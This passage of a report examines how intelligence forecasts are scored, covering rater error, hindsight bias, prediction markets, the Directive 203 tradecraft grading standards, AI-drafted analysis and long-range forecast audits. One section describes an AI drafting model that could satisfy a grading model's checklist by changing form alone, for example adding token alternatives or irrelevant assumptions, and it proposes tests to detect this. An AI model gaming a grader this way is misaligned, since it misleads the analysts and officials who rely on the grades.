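Lehner and colleagues tried the method on 14 documents: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and the declassified key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates. The documents yielded 237 events. The three people who read all of them had worked in intelligence or national policy, and their inferred probabilities agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.70). The raters reached a verdict on 187 events, of which 115 had happened and 72 had not. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time, compared with 90% in the Canadian study.

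The mean absolute error was 0.356, not far below the 0.50 from always answering 50%. For the Iraq estimate alone it was 0.486. Readers of that estimate inferred an average probability of 62% for the 12 events that happened and 58% for the 14 that did not, so it barely helped them tell the two groups apart.

Calibration looked much better, with the inferred probabilities differing from the actual frequencies by an average of 11 percentage points across all the documents. For example, of the 51 events with an inferred probability of about 90%, 41 (80%) happened.

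The error score looks poor despite good calibration because the estimates mostly cover events their writers consider likely, and leave out events that are obviously going to happen or obviously not. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 75% to everything has an expected absolute error of 0.375 (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75), so an error of 0.356 is compatible with excellent calibration. This selection also lowers discrimination. Of the inferred probabilities, 61% lay between 70% and 90%, and together they explained 28% of the variance in outcomes, against 76% for the Canadian forecasts. The Canadian figure was probably higher partly because those forecasts mixed positive and negative wording, which the American estimates largely lack.

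Some of the 11-point gap must be chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically be off by about 8 points on a group of 20 events at 75%. The 50 unsettled events are a larger worry. Raters could answer "I don't know" when the wording was too vague to judge, so many of the vague forecasts included at the method's first step drop out at its third. If readers gave the unsettled events 80% on average, the mean absolute error over all 237 could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.45, depending on how those events turned out.

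### Estimating the raters' own mistakes

Disagreement between raters shows that at least one of them is wrong, and Lehner and colleagues used it to estimate how often. Suppose each rater is right with probability a, and they make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

An agreement rate of 79% gives a value for a of about 88%. This can then correct the frequencies in a calibration table. If raters are right with probability a and a share t of the events truly happened, the share they record as having happened will be, on average,

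recorded share = t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − a).

If raters are 90% accurate and 75% of events happened, the raters will report on average that 70% did, and an evaluator can correct the 70% back to 75%. Lehner and colleagues also allowed for how many raters supported each verdict. Under the same assumptions, two raters who agree are right about 98% of the time. The correction raised the estimated share that happened from 80.4% to 84.2% for the 51 events at 90%, but it changed the scores very little overall.

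This kind of correction pushes frequencies away from 50%, so it tends to make overconfident forecasters look better. It also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, that they are all equally accurate, that they recognise events as well as non-events, and that an event is as likely as not before anyone looks into it. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because raters often rely on the same news reports. If those reports were wrong about one event in ten, and each rater independently misread 12% of them, the raters would still agree 79% of the time but be right only about 80% of the time. For "major driver", it isn't even clear what would count as a mistake, because two raters could define the term differently and both be right.

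### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias means that people, once they know an outcome, tend to think it was more predictable than it was and to remember their own forecasts as closer to it. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman cite Philip Tetlock's finding that political analysts misremembered their forecasts as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what had happened. An analyst who said 60% may remember 70% if the event occurred and 50% if it did not.

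This drift can change a score substantially. An analyst who gives 60% to many events, of which 60% happen, has a Brier score of 0.24. If the remembered numbers are scored instead, it improves to about 0.15. Vague language makes self-deception easier, because an analyst who wrote "fair chance" has no number to check a flattering memory against. Lehner and colleagues suspect that analysts sincerely remember such phrases as meaning "probable" when the event happens and "improbable" when it doesn't.

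The inferred probability method does not rely on the authors' memories, but hindsight can still influence its readers. For 11 of the 14 documents, readers inferred the probabilities years after publication, when they may have known what happened. As a check, Lehner and colleagues had readers do the same for three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 in March of that year. Calibration was about the same as for comparable older documents (an average gap of 13 points, against 15), and the probabilities better distinguished events that happened from those that didn't. If hindsight had improved the older scores, the newer ones should have been worse.

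The check is weak because the two groups of documents covered different events. Of the 52 settled events in the 2011 documents, 14 were about Sudan. Readers inferred an average probability of 7.5% for those 14, and none of them happened. Easy cases like these could hide a considerable bias in the older readings. Lehner and colleagues recommend including some readers who know little about the subject. An agency could also avoid the problem by collecting readers' probabilities on the day it publishes a report.

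### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

American agencies also used to run a classified prediction market, in which employees used points to buy and sell shares in possible events. The price of a share served as the group's probability. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market with 41 well-regarded reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. They drew 99 questions from the reports and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts who took no part in the market read the reports, though most questions had only two or three readers. Each reader gave a personal forecast, then estimated the probability that the report implied, and later updated the personal forecast.

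The market's mean absolute error was 0.302, and the reports' was 0.416. The market had newer information, since its questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports were published. But its lead was smallest for the questions with the longest delays, and when readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent events, the reports' error fell only to 0.394. Later news therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

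Neither source was well calibrated. Only eight of the 24 events to which the reports gave about 70% happened, and only four of the 15 to which the market gave about 70%. About 18 of all 99 events happened, so giving every event a probability of zero would have produced an absolute error of about 0.18, well below the market's. Nobody could have known beforehand that this would work so well, but it shows that outperforming the reports proves little about the market.

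Converting loose passages into exact questions may have caused some of the overprediction. In Stastny and Lehner's fictional example, a report warns of a greater risk of widespread violence, and the matching question is whether a clash will kill at least 100 people within a week before a set date. Each added condition makes the event less likely, and readers may not have lowered their probabilities enough. But this can't be the whole explanation, because errors were similar on the 28 questions that kept the reports' vaguer wording.

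Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that the readers' numbers did not reliably represent the reports. Readers had written down their own forecasts just before saying what the report implied, and the two sets of numbers correlated at 0.52. Mandel also calculated Brier scores that the original study had not published.

| Forecast | Mean Brier score |
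|---|---|
| Reports, as readers understood them | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading | 0.150 |

Working alone, the readers were about as accurate as the market, and they did worse only when they had to guess what a report implied. The reports scored best when the readers who were the best forecasters interpreted them. Mandel concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it.

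Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that two forecasts of the same events will be correlated even without bias. Someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a weather site's forecast will find that the two match quite well, because both are higher in summer. To remove this effect, they compared each reader's opinions with the probabilities that other readers took from the reports. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both numbers came from the same reader. The squares of these correlations differ by about 0.12, so they attribute roughly 12% of the variation in inferred probabilities to readers' personal opinions.

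That is probably too low. Analysts who follow the same news tend to share opinions, and if they all fill the gaps in a report with the same opinion, the correlation between different readers rises too. The reports did leave gaps, because readers' interpretations differed by 50 points or more on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers.

Lehner and Stastny also defend their method by saying that they set out to measure the reports as readers understand them. This is reasonable to measure, since officials also bring their own opinions to a report. But this measure mixes the quality of the analysts' judgment with the clarity of their prose, and it cannot show that a market forecasts better than the analysts do. Mandel proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, and either turning the analysts' words into numbers by a fixed rule or asking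 them for numbers directly.

The reports still helped their readers. In 37 cases, a reader's forecast moved in the opposite direction from the report's, and 32 of those forecasts became more accurate. Readers apparently learned from the analysis even when they rejected its conclusion.

### Which objections to scoring survive

Many analysts doubt that anyone should attempt this kind of scoring. A common argument is that an estimate of "likely" can never be wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Friedman and Zeckhauser convincingly answer that this is true of one estimate but not of hundreds, just as a poker player who misjudges the odds can win a hand but will lose over a year. Another is that each intelligence question is unique, so the results can't be meaningfully combined. But the purpose of scoring is to learn how reliable the analysts are, and their judgment matters because past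 frequencies can't answer these questions.

An agency could still test estimates that give no numbers by counting how often events called "remote", "unlikely" or "likely" happen and checking that the frequencies rise in that order. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider the inferred probability method too laborious for routine use. They propose that analysts enter their main judgments in a database when they submit a report, with a private number if they wish.

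Smith thought that a full audit of nearly twenty years of estimates would involve at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people could keep up if each checked one judgment a day. With weekends off, it would take five or six people, which is still a small number for an intelligence service.

Smith also complained that most of the judgments were too easy for a good score to mean much. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that scores depend on difficulty. The best possible forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.25 on coin tosses, but about 0.07 on whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace. They recommend comparing only analysts who work on similar problems. An agency can then rank its teams, but it can't tell whether any of them is good enough.

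A document can also mislead through its overall tone. In a September 1962 estimate, the agencies discussed at length whether the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba, but according to Smith, they never even wrote that it "probably" would not. Readers still got that impression, and Robert Kennedy later recalled that the estimate had ruled out the missiles "without reservation". Asking people to read the whole document and state the probability it conveys addresses this problem fairly well, and better than counting phrases does.

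If analysts predict how other countries would respond to an American action and the United States never takes it, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The inferred probability method leaves out such conditional forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser also concede that judgments about leaders' preferences and states of mind can rarely be verified. They suggest that evaluators might enter 0.5 when an outcome seems as likely as not to have occurred, but this would make the Brier score look better than it should, as the middle values did in the Canadian study.

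The most serious surviving objection is that a warning can prevent the event it predicts. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman propose testing for this by sorting forecasts according to whether they influenced events and comparing the scores. They saw no hint of the effect in the ten documents they had scored by then. But eight of those documents came from Stratfor and Jane's, whose forecasts are much less likely to change American policy than a National Intelligence Estimate. Sorting the forecasts would also require someone to judge what would have happened without them.

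Judgments about present or past facts avoid this difficulty. In the 2007 estimate on Iran, the agencies judged that the country had halted its nuclear weapons programme, and assessed when it had stopped, whether it had started again and how much fissile material it had imported. Friedman and Zeckhauser count all of these as estimates, because the facts existed but the agencies could not prove them. Such judgments need no deadline, and no later American policy could change whether Iran had already stopped. An evaluator could score them whenever reliable evidence emerged, but Iran would have some control over what emerged and when.

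## AI-written intelligence analysis graded on its method

American intelligence agencies seldom check their estimates against events, but they grade reports on method, such as how analysts describe sources and support conclusions. AI systems have begun to write material that will be graded the same way. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he also described future AI assistants that will help analysts draft key judgments and check drafts against tradecraft standards, the agencies' rules for sourcing, arguing and wording their analysis.

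Accounts differ on how much of that first report the AI wrote. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as produced with no human involvement. SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls it only "AI-assisted" in *AI+Intelligence Summit*. If analysts chose the evidence and corrected the draft, the report's quality is weak evidence of what the AI can do alone.

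Agencies are still working out how to validate such output. In June 2026 The Cipher Brief reported Ellis saying that analysts were experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite it. The same month Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University wrote in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, that analysts could not learn from current tradecraft how to validate "machine-sourced judgments". Citation rules are further along, and Federal News Network reports that the agencies' sourcing standards already cover AI-generated material. On analytic bias, ODNI's *ICD 505*, the agencies' directive on AI, only refers readers to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the tradecraft standards for human analysts.

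### Directive 203 and its nine standards

Directive 203 grew out of two failures. The agencies did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in October 2002 they wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring "proper analytic tradecraft". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the directive's standards in 2007. According to ODNI, its director approved them again in 2015 and 2023. The 2015 version, *Analytic Standards*, lists nine tradecraft standards.

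| Standard | What a report should do |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods |
| Uncertainty | State how likely events are and explain the doubts |
| Distinguishing | Separate reported information from assumptions and judgments |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations or outcomes |
| Relevance | Address readers' concerns and the implications for them |
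| Argument | Support a clear main message with evidence and coherent reasoning |
| Consistency | Explain any change from earlier judgments |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments the available information allows |
| Visuals | Use charts, maps and other images where they help |

Every agency must grade its own reports on these standards, and ODNI also reviews reports from across the agencies. ODNI's grading guide is not public, but *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) describes it. Two raters agree on marks for a report, and a third checks them. On eight of the standards, raters mark the report poor (0 points), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3). For accuracy, they instead choose "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned" to describe the wording of the report's judgments.

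Raters have little choice but to grade the method, because when an analyst finishes a report, the events it forecasts have not happened, and another government is usually hiding the present facts it estimates. Raters can check only whether a judgment is clear enough for somebody to test later. The directive states that clarity "permits assessment for accuracy when all necessary information is available", but it doesn't assign anyone to make that assessment.

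A statement that Iraq had chemical weapons would get the best mark for accuracy because it is clear and unconditional. Raters could catch this mistake, which led to the standards, only by finding fault with the report's sources, assumptions or reasoning.

### How consistently people apply the standards

Marcoci and colleagues tested whether different raters give the same report similar marks. They recruited 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays, trained them for two hours, and had each grade 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. The researchers left out the consistency standard because there were no earlier reports to compare against. Reliability here means the share of variation in total marks that comes from differences between reports rather than from disagreement among raters.

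| Raters whose marks are averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

A single rater's marks therefore depend more on the rater than on the report. With three raters, the number ODNI uses, reliability is 0.61, just high enough for researchers to conventionally call it good, although these raters, unlike ODNI's, did not discuss their marks. Dropping the visuals standard would raise the three-rater figure to 0.76, almost as large a gain as doubling the number of raters.

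Marks for accuracy correlated only weakly with the rest of the marks, at 0.19, compared with 0.38 to 0.53 for every other standard except visuals. Accuracy also counted for less in the total than visuals did, with a maximum of two points instead of three.

Raters complained that the guide encouraged "box-ticking". One said it rewarded reports for including headings and separating information, even when they did so badly. Another recalled a report that didn't address the question but scored very well because it presented a clear message. Agreement between raters can't rule out this problem, since they may all be rewarding the same headings. Van Gelder points out that there is no independent measure of a report's quality to compare the marks with. His research group found that the marks broadly matched its own members' assessments, but those assessments are also opinions.

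### A scorecard for AI systems

In 2019 a public-private team backed by ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security turned the nine standards into a checklist for AI, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary system that sorts an analyst's incoming reports into topics, gives each topic a title and writes a summary. An evaluator gives the system 0 to 3 points on each standard.

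On the distinguishing standard, the evaluator checks whether users can tell the system's output apart from the evidence it used. The imaginary system earns a "good" because it shows how many reports each summary came from and links to them. Its developers also document the assumptions behind their choice of data and model. The system might still do poorly on the alternatives standard if it offers only one topic, title and summary when the data are too thin or noisy to justify a single answer.

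Under Directive 203, human analysts should state the assumptions on which a particular argument depends and explain what follows if those assumptions are wrong. A developer's document covers the assumptions built into the system, but not the ones behind a particular summary. A summary can also misstate its sources even if it links to all of them, and the links help only readers who have time to follow them. A 2024 report from Harvard's Belfer Center examined whether AI can meet the directive's standards on distinguishing evidence from assumptions and judgments and on analyzing alternatives. It urged ODNI to update the directive to make clear who is responsible for the analysis.

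In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) tested whether people did better work with systems that got higher scorecard ratings. They built two versions of each of two systems, one designed to get a high rating and the other a low one. In the first experiment, 146 airport security officers used face-matching software to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. In the second, 23 intelligence analysts used a summarising tool to investigate a fictional terrorist threat. Both tasks had known answers, and participants rated the systems afterwards.

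| | Version built to rate highly | Version built to rate poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' total rating (9–36) | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| Officers' rating for accuracy (1–4) | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Officers' correct decisions | 77% | 75% |
| Analysts' total rating (9–36) | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Analysts' rating for accuracy (1–4) | 3.18 | 1.92 |
| Average mark for analysts' reports | 2.82 | 3.33 |

Neither difference in performance was statistically significant. The officers' results make it unlikely that the true gain exceeded about five percentage points. There were so few analysts that the better-rated tool could plausibly have improved their reports by one point or worsened them by two.

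The officers also gave the better-rated version higher marks for accuracy, although the face-matching software made similar errors in both. That version displayed the software's confidence and offered more detail about how it worked. The officers trusted it more on one of two standard questionnaires and spent about two seconds longer on each decision. The software alone was right on about 60% of the hard pairs and over 95% of the easy ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy would be roughly 78%, so officers using either version did no better than the software would have done alone.

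These results suggest that the scorecard is a poor measure of reliability. It seems to measure how transparent a system's workings are, which users value. But if users trust a system more when it is no more accurate, they may check it less carefully for mistakes.

### What a model means by "likely"

The uncertainty standard seems the easiest for software to check, because the directive prescribes the vocabulary. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%, with matching terms for low probabilities. A program can quickly find any probability term the directive doesn't list. It is harder to check whether a system that writes "likely" would give a number between 55% and 80% if asked for one.

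*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the percentages that language models and 123 survey respondents assigned to 17 expressions of uncertainty. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median answer was 15 points away from people's for "likely" and 10 points away for "unlikely", but the same for "almost certain" and "about even". Its median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese, though the Chinese phrase may not be an exact equivalent.

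Suppose a model writes "likely" for events with an 80% chance and readers take the word to mean 65%. The misunderstanding worsens the readers' expected Brier score by 0.15², or about 0.02, which is sizeable compared with the Canadian analysts' score of 0.074. A grader would not notice the problem, because "likely" is an approved term.

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of measurements, such as the heights of 20 specimens, and asked it to choose the phrase that best described the probability that the next one would fall within some range. An evaluator can check these answers immediately against the data. GPT-4 did better than chance but was far from fully consistent. It scored well on a measure that penalised it for choosing a weaker phrase as the event became more likely, but it did so by choosing the same phrase every time. Its score dropped steeply on a stricter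 measure that required the phrase to change when the data warranted a different one.

Both models are several generations old, so these gaps may have closed. Ordinary usage is also the wrong target for an agency that has its own table of probability terms, which it can include in the model's instructions. It would be more useful to test whether 55–80% of the events a current model calls "likely" happen, but that requires knowing the outcomes.

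### The case for grading method, and the case against

Grading a report on its method has several advantages. A supervisor can send back a badly sourced report before any official reads it, whereas an outcome score comes after the decision. This kind of grading also works for explanations of past events, which made up a quarter of the Canadian judgments, and for conditional forecasts whose conditions are never met. And analysts needn't lose marks for bad luck, which may not even out over the few forecasts made by someone covering a single country.

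An analyst's finished report usually leaves out much of the work behind it, such as the hypotheses considered and the weight given to each source's biases. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that analysts with well-designed AI tools could record each step in a searchable log, which would give graders much more of the method to examine.

Grading analysis on its method is worth much less if good method doesn't lead to accurate judgments. Tetlock and Mellers argued in 2011 that the agencies had relied heavily on that link without testing it. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Tetlock trace the standards to the ideas of influential insiders, whose prestige took the place of proper testing, and suggest that some of the recommended practices may make analysis worse. Raters in the study by Marcoci and colleagues described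 one way this could happen. A report could earn a "fair" for stating a probability without explaining it but lose marks for a flawed explanation, so analysts who notice this have a reason to explain less.

The agencies could use existing records to test whether better method goes with more accurate forecasts. ODNI's raters enter their marks in a database, so an evaluator could take old reports whose forecasts can now be settled and check whether those with better marks have better Brier scores. Unreliable marks would weaken the observed correlation, which equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the marks' reliability. If the true correlation were 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.23 with three raters per report, and the evaluator would need about 140 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With one rater per report, the evaluator would need about 235.

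Reviews of that size are feasible. In February 2026 the CIA announced that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 reports, after a presidential advisory board had examined hundreds from the previous decade (CIA, 2026). The agency said the 19 fell short of tradecraft standards and were not politically independent. One, from July 2020, warned that pandemic-related shortages of contraceptives threatened economic development. By 2026 a reviewer could have compared that warning with what happened, but the announcement mentions no such comparison for any of the reports. Readers who suspect the analysts or the reviewers of bias therefore have only competing opinions about method to judge by.

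### When one model writes and another grades

The CIA's planned assistants would both help draft judgments and compare drafts with the standards. If one model revised a report until another model's grades stopped improving, some of the changes would help readers, such as replacing vague terms or adding a missing source. But a model can satisfy much of the checklist by rewriting the text, without any new information about the subject. It can add a section on alternatives after reaching a conclusion, or list assumptions that had no bearing on that conclusion. Pfaff warns that AI-generated assessments already sound authoritative enough for analysts to give them too much weight, and this kind of revision would probably make them sound even more authoritative.

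The evidence on this arrangement is indirect, since Marcoci and colleagues studied only human raters. Averaging made their marks more reliable because people make different mistakes, but copies of one model probably share many of theirs. Suppose that 40% of the variation in a model's marks reflects the quality of the reports, 30% reflects a bias towards tidy headings that every copy shares, and 30% is random. Averaging the marks of many copies removes only the random part. The averages would then barely change from one batch of copies to the next, but about 43% of the remaining variation would come from the bias towards tidy headings.

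An agency can test whether a model is grading form rather than method without waiting for outcomes. An evaluator could take a sound report and reverse what one of its sources said, or replace a serious alternative with an irrelevant one, while keeping the layout the same. If the model's marks don't fall, it is mostly grading form. Lower marks would show that it can detect bad method, which is useful, but not whether the reports it scores higher are more accurate.

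CIA director John Ratcliffe promised in June 2026 that the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct" as it adopts AI (Ratcliffe 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). To correct its course, the agency has to find out which AI-drafted judgments were wrong. Pfaff recommends that analysts mark which parts of a report came from AI and record the prompts, and that agencies later review cases in which AI-derived judgments led to mistakes. If analysts also recorded a probability for each judgment, an evaluator could score the accurate judgments as well as the mistaken ones.

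## Long-range forecasts scored years later

An agency that records a probability with each judgment can score some judgments within months, but others may take decades. A delayed-resolution audit scores the slow ones. The evaluator stores the judgments, writes down what will count as the outcome, waits, and then scores the whole set. Without such a record, people mostly remember the forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong, and those cases can't show how often experts are right.

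### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

Tetlock's early research on political experts mostly concerned events one to five years ahead, but in 1988 and 1997 he also asked small groups about the next 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last deadline had passed in 2022.

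Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would "officially declare itself in possession of nuclear weapons", backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave probabilities for 40 possible secessions and border changes over the same periods. Fifteen forecasters counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because they had worked or published on it, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists. Everyone spent only about a minute on each country.

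The researchers wanted questions on which experts had a fair chance to show their expertise, so they chose things that change slowly, where between 5% and 25% of the candidates would change over 25 years. They avoided questions that were impossible to answer, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, and questions that were too easy, such as whether Pakistan or Iceland was more likely to test a nuclear bomb. They also left out most of the world's countries, because adding more countries with obvious answers, like Iceland, would have improved everybody's score.

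The table gives the Brier scores, along with those of two simple baselines. One assigns every candidate a probability equal to the share that actually changed, which nobody could have known in advance, and the other always assigns 0%.

| Question | Share that changed | Experts | Non-experts | Always the true share | Always 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
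| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The proliferation experts did much better than both rivals over 10 and 25 years, and better than the generalists. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to the candidates that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. A smaller share of the experts' alarms were also false. When experts gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply by Tetlock and his co-authors to commentaries on the study, adds that the experts' advantage held at any alarm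 threshold a decision-maker might choose.

Experts on borders had no such advantage. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, suggests that proliferation is so technical that even a well-informed outsider will miss important things. That is plausible, but with only two topics to compare, almost any difference between them could explain the result.

Scores got worse with time on both subjects, partly because more things change in 25 years than in five, which raises the outcome variance. Comparing the forecasters with the baseline that uses the true share removes most of this effect. The proliferation experts' error was about two-thirds lower than the baseline's over 10 years and half lower over 25. On borders, the error of both kinds of forecaster was about a third lower than the baseline's over five and 10 years, but only about a tenth lower over 25. Skill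 therefore faded on both subjects, and on borders little remained after 25 years.

### How much three countries can prove

The researchers compared experts and non-experts on 126 combinations of candidate, year of forecast and horizon. Only ten had a positive outcome, and these came from just three countries. India and then Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The significance test treated the 126 combinations as independent, so it overstates how certain the experts' advantage is.

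The published averages and spreads imply that roughly half of the experts' advantage in Brier scores over 25 years comes from the three countries that tested weapons, and the other half from lower probabilities for candidates that never did. This is somewhat reassuring, because people who were merely less worried about proliferation would have scored better on the second group but worse on the first, and the experts scored better on both.

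A single event can determine which group of forecasters scores better. In 1997, proliferation experts put the probability of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while non-experts put it at 13%. No such attack occurred, so the experts scored better. One attack before 2007 would have reversed the order, and nobody can tell from the absence of an attack whether the risk was low or the world was lucky.

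The answer scale also hid differences that matter for rare disasters. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10% and were told to round anything closer to 0% than to 10% down to 0%. As a result, a 0% answer, which made up 65% of the total, could mean 4% or one in a million. This rounding barely affects the Brier score but makes the logarithmic score unusable without replacing the zeros, so Tetlock and colleagues changed them to 1%. They attribute the predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

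### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed to be scored later. Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and that the organisers would pay prizes for accuracy only after the 2024 and 2030 questions had come due. The organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

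The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, says that 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. Its summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public was much less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

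Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat over two or three years because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The proliferation experts had also only tied with the "always 0%" rule over five years. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

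Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

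Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts were further off on climate technology and the superforecasters on AI, so the overall tie between them probably depends on how many questions of each kind happened to come due first.

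### Two surprises among 38 questions

The institute singles out these six results as surprises, but they amount to only about two independent ones. The four AI results largely share a cause, since language models improved much faster than most people expected, and both climate results reflect the slow growth of expensive new technology. If errors on the four AI questions had a pairwise correlation of 0.7, the questions would carry about as much information as 1.3 unrelated ones (4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.7)). Recruiting more participants would not help, because all of them would face the same two surprises.

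Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe how a shared cause can also let a forecaster win by luck. Suppose a forecaster in September 2024 treats one result of the coming US presidential election as certain and answers dozens of questions about 2025 accordingly. That forecaster has about an even chance of outscoring a rival who allowed for both results. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one election can't determine the ranking.

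*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) adds some evidence from forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores that an earlier project had commissioned. When these were first scored, around the time of the tournament, the true results were far above what forecasters had thought likely. The tournament's participants then made the same kind of mistake. This makes a bias towards underestimating AI progress more believable, though both sets of forecasts covered the same few years of rapid improvement in the same technology.

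The organisers hoped short-run scores would show whose views about the distant future to trust. In 2023, the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported a median probability of human extinction by 2100 of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, with the widest disagreement over AI. But short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about any of the long-run risks.

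This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because unreliable scores can hide one, as they can with the marks for intelligence reports. If only a fifth of the variation in short-run scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.13, which would probably not be statistically significant in a study of 169 people. A strong correlation would also have been hard to interpret. Participants who expect AI to advance quickly may also worry more about it, and unexpectedly fast progress would have raised their scores on four questions at once. If progress had stalled, the less worried participants would have scored better for the same reason.

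*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking forecasters' accuracy on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can build a track record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI itself. It also says that extending such methods to long-range questions is an open problem. The tournament's results so far give little reason to think anyone has solved it.

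### Why the first results to arrive mislead

A question about whether an event will happen by 2050 resolves as yes as soon as the event happens, but it cannot resolve as no until 2050 is over. The first questions to resolve are therefore not a random sample of all the questions.

Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2050. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so 40 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the 25 years. A second forecaster, an alarmist, gives every event a 90% chance. An evaluator who doesn't want to wait until 2050 scores only the forecasts that have already resolved.

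| Scored at the end of | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Brier score for 40% | Brier score for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 2040 | 24 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 2049 | 38 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
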